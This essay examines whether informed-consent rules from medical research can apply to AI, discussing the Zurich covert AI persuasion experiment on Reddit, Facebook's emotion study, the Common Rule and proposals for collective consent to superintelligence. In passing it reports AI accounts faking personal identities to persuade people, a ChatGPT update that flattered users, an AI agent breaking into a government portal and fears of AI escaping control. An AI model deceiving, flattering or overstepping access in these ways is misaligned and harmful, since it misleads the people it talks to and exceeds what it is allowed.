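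The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape. Another criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments in *How Far Did They Go?* and found that 43% claimed a personal identity or experience. The researchers who ran the experiment said they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless.

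The persuasion rates are less impressive than they look. The team replied to 1,061 posts but counted only the 478 that were not later deleted. It randomly assigned posts to the three kinds of AI reply, but human users chose which posts to answer, so the comparison with people was not randomised. Nobody checked whether people who awarded a delta still held the new opinion a week later. Profiling people was the most intrusive part of the experiment, and it made no detectable difference, since the rates with and without it were almost the same and their margins of error overlapped.

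The ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" in April 2024 and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The researchers broke the forum's rules and told participants nothing. The university said the committee's opinions were recommendations with no legal force. Swiss law requires ethics approval for research on disease and the human body, but not for most social science. In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) add that the researchers switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without going back to the committee. American rules forbid such changes until a review board approves them, unless someone is in immediate danger.

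The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university has never publicly named the researchers. It said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that responsibility therefore lay with the team. If that is right, the university no longer controlled the study when it started, although its committee had advised on it.

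### Could they have asked first?

The researchers said in their defence that telling people about the AI would have made the study impossible. This is a respectable argument in research ethics, and American rules allow for it. *Protection of Human Subjects*, the current text of the Common Rule on eCFR, lets a board waive consent if a study carries no more than minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead without the waiver and does not harm people's rights or welfare. Researchers should also tell participants afterwards where appropriate.

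Whether the risk was minimal is debatable. Under the rule, it is compared with the risks of daily life, and people on Reddit encounter lies every day. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, thinks the fake trauma counsellor probably meant the study was no longer low-risk. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, she says she would have required the moderators' permission, much as researchers ask a school's administration before studying the school. She admits she might not have foreseen what the AI would pretend to be.

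Later studies have weakened the claim that no other method would do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three large experiments on AI persuasion in which every participant gave consent. Those were survey experiments, in which people know they are in a study and may behave differently. But Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied hidden persuasion over a longer period in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot for research, let them get used to it for four weeks, and then had it quietly argue with some of them about universal basic income whenever the subject fitted. The participants had agreed to join a study but did not know what the chatbot would try to do.

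After eight weeks, the hidden arguments had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. The hidden arguments had less effect mainly for lack of opportunity, since 40% of the people assigned to hidden persuasion never had a conversation in which basic income came up. The experiment shows that researchers can study covert AI persuasion in everyday use with people who signed up to be studied, but it does not test what anonymous accounts can do on a debating forum, where everyone has come to argue.

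Individual consent would not have removed every objection to the Zurich experiment. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Sarah Gilbert, a Cornell researcher, argued that the experiment had damaged the forum itself, because users would now wonder whether they were debating bots. Even if every poster had agreed to take part, thousands of other people would still have read those threads and believed the stories in them.

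### Facebook and ordinary product tests

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the mix of emotional posts that about 690,000 users saw. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words themselves, by about one word in a thousand. When the results appeared in 2014 in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS), many users were furious.

The paper, which had two academic coauthors, treated Facebook's data policy as informed consent because every user had accepted it. Facebook did not add the word "research" to that policy until four months after the experiment. According to *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, Cornell University's review board decided it had nothing to review because Facebook had run the experiment and Cornell's professor saw only the results. However, the Facebook paper credits the professor with helping to design the research.

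PNAS published an expression of concern, reproduced by Retraction Watch, which said that Facebook's data collection might not have been fully consistent with the principles of consent and opting out. It also said that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. The Zurich researchers got into trouble mainly because they had told a university what they were doing and then ignored its advice. A company that ran the same experiment on its own website might not have had to consult anyone.

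Most product testing falls outside the Common Rule for two reasons. The company uses no federal research money, and the rule defines research as work designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", which excludes a test of two button colours. AI companies test new models on their users in the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people and encourage their doubts and impulses. OpenAI said that tests on a small share of users had looked good because those users liked the update. It began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

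American officials have had several chances to close this gap. A presidential advisory committee recommended covering private research in the 1990s, and President Clinton supported the idea. The usual objection, according to *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* (2014), was that such a rule would be cumbersome and hard to enforce when most of the studies carry little risk. In 2017, according to the Federal Register, the government declined to extend the Common Rule even to clinical trials without federal funding.

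A better argument for exempting product tests from consent rules is that testing a change is more careful than launching it untested. A company that may change its product for everyone without asking should not need permission to try the change on 1% of users first. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist, and her colleagues reported in 2019 that people often object to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everybody. A consent rule that covered tests but not launches could make companies test less. If the danger comes from the change itself, a rule should cover the launch as well.

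### Is building AI an experiment on everyone?

Linnet Taylor, who studies data governance at Tilburg University, applies the word "experiment" to product launches too. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, she calls generative AI "an extreme case of unregulated experimentation-as-innovation". Software companies release unfinished products and learn from what users do with them, so the public does the testing. Her examples of the results include lawyers who filed briefs with invented citations. This also harms the opposing side, who may never have used a chatbot.

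Other writers object to the AI that companies hope to build next. The journalist Sigal Samuel argued in Vox in 2024 that companies trying to build a general-purpose system that outperforms humans should get the public's permission first. She did not object to AI for a specific task, such as translation. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* complains that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked people whether they wanted chatbots. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks that asking would not help. He argues that nobody can give informed consent to a superintelligent system because nobody can explain or predict what it would do.

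The idea is older than modern AI. In *Ethics in Engineering* (1983), the philosopher Mike Martin and the engineer Roland Schinzinger described engineering as social experimentation, because engineers never know everything about how a bridge or a reactor will behave and learn the rest after people have started to depend on it. Martin and Schinzinger concluded that engineers should seek something like informed consent from the public. They suggested that a group with similar interests and exposure to the risk could consent on behalf of affected people whom engineers cannot identify.

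On this definition, almost every new product is an experiment, including the first smartphones, so we cannot use the label to decide which products need permission. The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel has a more useful approach. He calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of it to judge its risks and benefits, and then asks what would make the experiment acceptable. His 2016 list of 16 conditions includes monitoring the effects, containing the hazards, expanding gradually, keeping the ability to stop and getting approval from a democratically legitimate body.

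AI companies already meet some of these conditions in part, though no democratic body approves their training runs. The companies often give a new model to a small group first, and if they have not published its weights, they can monitor how customers use it and withdraw it.

### Where the analogy breaks down

A drug trial has a list of subjects, and an AI company could make a similar list of its users, but it could not list everyone else its product affects. The officials who ran Australia's Medicare portal had no dealings with the OpenAI agent that broke into it. If superintelligent AI could kill everyone, as some researchers fear, the subjects would include people not yet born.

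Ignorance of the risks is less of an obstacle to consent than Yampolskiy suggests. The first people to take a new drug also face unknown dangers, and the Common Rule requires researchers to warn them, when appropriate, of risks that are "currently unforeseeable". Volunteers can sensibly agree because the danger is mostly to themselves and doctors start with a low dose in a few people. Someone could likewise agree to try an unpredictable chatbot. But nobody can promise that the harm from a superintelligence would stay within a known limit or affect only the people who agreed.

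Participants in a trial can leave at any time without penalty. Anyone can close a chatbot, but a translator who has lost work to AI cannot withdraw from its effects on the job market. A company may already have trained a model on a person's old posts, and cannot easily remove them from the model.

Consent rules also depend on researchers needing federal money or permission to sell a drug. A frontier AI company pays for its training runs with private investment and needs no federal approval to sell the resulting model. Congress would have to pass a law to create that leverage, for instance one requiring a licence.

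Clever drafting might resolve all of these differences, but the last one concerns the purpose of consent. If a patient refuses to join a drug trial, the trial goes ahead without that patient, so both the patient and the researchers get what they want. But when everyone shares the same risk, a refusal must either stop the whole project or have no effect.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson made this objection in a 2006 article, *Informed Consent Out of Context*. He argued that informed consent gives each person a veto, and that it is unrealistic to give one to everyone an engineering project affects. Suppose each person has a 99.9% chance of agreeing to a project, independently of the others. The chance that all agree is about 37% for 1,000 people and about one in 22,000 for 10,000 people. A rule of unanimous consent would therefore block nearly everything, including projects that almost everyone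 wants.

Requiring consent from every affected person would block restrictions on AI as well as its development. Medical ethics can treat "no experiment" as the neutral outcome because a patient who refuses still gets ordinary care. A long halt to AI development is not neutral in this way, because it would also affect people who have not consented to it. For example, a person with an incurable disease might want to accept the risk of AI development in the hope of a treatment.

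Hansson's other complaint was that consent comes too late. A patient accepts or refuses a treatment that someone else has already chosen. People who live near a planned road usually want a say in where it goes, and a yes-or-no question at the end doesn't give them one. Similarly, people might want to influence which AI systems companies build, who profits and what happens to displaced workers. Asking them whether they accept superintelligence wouldn't give them a say in any of these decisions.

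### Using AI as a form of consent

A common reply to critics such as Taylor and Samuel is that people have already agreed by using the products. ChatGPT had 100 million users within about two months of its launch, and nobody forced them to use it.

This is a fair point for harms that fall mostly on the user. Someone who knows that chatbots make mistakes and still asks one for a recipe has accepted the risk of getting a bad recipe, and a signed form would add nothing. But the user has to know about the risk. The people who got the flattering version of ChatGPT did not know that OpenAI had made it more flattering, and Facebook's users did not know that accepting a data policy would put them in a psychology experiment.

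Choice can also be less free than it looks. Samuel points out that people adopt technology they dislike because they fear falling behind at work. An employee whose manager requires an AI tool agrees to use it in order to keep a job. The Common Rule requires researchers to minimise "coercion or undue influence" when they ask for consent, but not every form of economic pressure would count. Most of us treat employment contracts as valid even though people take jobs because they need money.

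The argument that people consent to AI by using it fails completely for the risks to everyone else. Using this year's chatbot does not show that someone agrees to next year's, let alone to superintelligence. And even if using AI counts as consent, the billions of people who have never used it have not consented, although a catastrophe would affect them too.

### What review boards must leave out

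The Common Rule is a poor model for judging dangers to society because, under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), a review board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The regulation gives effects on public policy as an example.

The clause has a good reason behind it. Without it, a board could block a study of welfare payments or policing because its members disliked the policies the results might support. Board members are also poorly placed to predict how people will use a discovery, since most were chosen for other expertise.

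But the clause excludes most of what worries people about AI. Suppose a university with a federal grant asks volunteers to talk to a new model that is unusually good at designing viruses. The board would check whether the conversations might upset the volunteers and whether the researchers would keep their names private, but not whether the finished model might help someone start an epidemic.

Some AI research would get little or no review from the board. The Common Rule protects living people whom researchers interact with or whose identifiable private information they use, and it exempts research that uses such information if it is publicly available. A team that trained a model on public web pages might therefore not need full review, even with federal money. The rule also did not cover the experiments that made bird flu spread between ferrets, because the subjects were animals. Extending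 the Common Rule to AI companies, as some critics of Facebook wanted, would protect the people in their tests but do almost nothing about a dangerous model.

### What carries over to AI

Medical researchers compete hard for money, credit and patents, yet they came to accept that someone else must approve a risky study before it begins. This is evidence that a competitive field can work under a system of prior permission. The evidence is limited, because medicine accepted the system only after public scandals and under pressure from the agencies that paid for the research.

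Consent rules also shifted the burden of justification to researchers. A risky study cannot start until a board finds the risks acceptable, so stopping it does not require proof that it is dangerous. With AI, the burden falls mostly on critics, who often lack access to the models.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. In a hypothetical group of 100 AI projects, ten are dangerous. Tests correctly classify half of the dangerous projects and half of the harmless ones, and are inconclusive for the rest. If critics must prove danger, five dangerous projects go ahead. If developers must prove safety, those five stop, but so do 45 harmless projects. That would be a terrible policy for ordinary software, but it might be a good one if a single dangerous project could kill millions of people.

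A review board for AI would also need to avoid the faults of the Zurich committee, whose advice was optional and whose authority over the researchers was unclear by the time they began. It would need a way to handle changes, too. A drug trial follows a fixed protocol, so departures from it are fairly obvious, but an AI company may alter its data, training methods and safeguards every week. Having to approve each change would stall the work, but if the board approved only the original plan, the resulting model might differ from the one it reviewed. As a compromise, the board could require a new review when a test shows that the model has gained a specified dangerous ability, but this depends on having tests that can detect that ability.

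### Substitutes for individual consent

A patient who arrives at hospital unconscious after a car crash can't consent to a clinical trial, and there may be no time to find a relative. Since 1996, American rules have let researchers enrol such patients under strict conditions. The patient's life must be in danger, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the experimental treatment must offer the patient a prospect of direct benefit. Researchers must also consult representatives of the local community and publicise the trial before it starts.

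From 2003 to 2006, Northfield used this procedure to test a blood substitute, PolyHeme, on about 700 trauma patients. People could opt out in advance by wearing a bracelet, but few would have known to ask for one. About 13% of the patients assigned to PolyHeme died within 30 days, compared with about 10% of the others, a difference that may have been due to chance. The FDA later declined to approve the product.

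This kind of consultation lets a board learn what worries people, but the community doesn't get a vote. Boards also consult the community because the patients cannot speak. The public can answer questions about AI, so an AI company has a much weaker excuse for consulting a few representatives and then deciding for itself.

Stanford University has tried to fill the gap left by the long-range effects clause. Since 2020, researchers seeking funding from certain Stanford programmes, starting with one for AI, have had to describe their project's risks to society and how they will reduce them. A panel from several disciplines discusses the statement with them, and the programmes release the money only after this process is complete. Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who created this Ethics and Society Review, evaluated its first year in a 2021 paper. All the researchers who responded were willing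 to use it again, and 58% said it had influenced their project's design.

Those answers are encouraging, but the respondents were judging their own university's process, and nobody measured whether society became any safer. The review also covers only people seeking Stanford funding. Still, it shows that a committee can discuss social risks without halting research. A regulator could adopt the same procedure for AI companies and give it legal force.

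Legislation comes closer to collective consent. Voters choose representatives, who can hear evidence, bind a minority and change the law later. Britain's fertility regulator held a long public consultation before Parliament voted in 2015 to allow embryos with DNA from three people. Samuel rejects the objection that the public knows too little about AI to take part in such a decision, arguing that voters can leave the technical details to others and still decide whether some kinds of AI should exist.

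The British vote was an easier case, though, because Parliament only gave couples the option of using the technique. A legislature that licensed superintelligence would be accepting a risk for people who had voted against it, and for people in other countries who had no vote. Congress cannot consent on behalf of Nigerians, for example. A treaty would cover more of the world, but some of the governments that signed it would be unelected.

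The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, asks for something broader. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is wide scientific agreement that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The statement does not define buy-in, which could mean a referendum, opinion polls or a vote in each country's parliament. These might produce different results. Polls are the easiest to carry out but also the easiest to sway, since people may respond very differently to a question about curing cancer than to one about losing control of AI.

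Any workable approval threshold would fall short of consent in the medical sense. If 70% of the world's people approved, more than two billion would still face a danger they had not accepted. Democracies routinely impose risks on minorities when they build airports or set speed limits, and most people think this is fair because the losses are limited and voters can reverse the decision. Neither would be true of a superintelligent system that escaped human control. This difference is a reason to demand a much larger majority than for an airport, and to ask scientists for strong evidence of safety before anyone votes.
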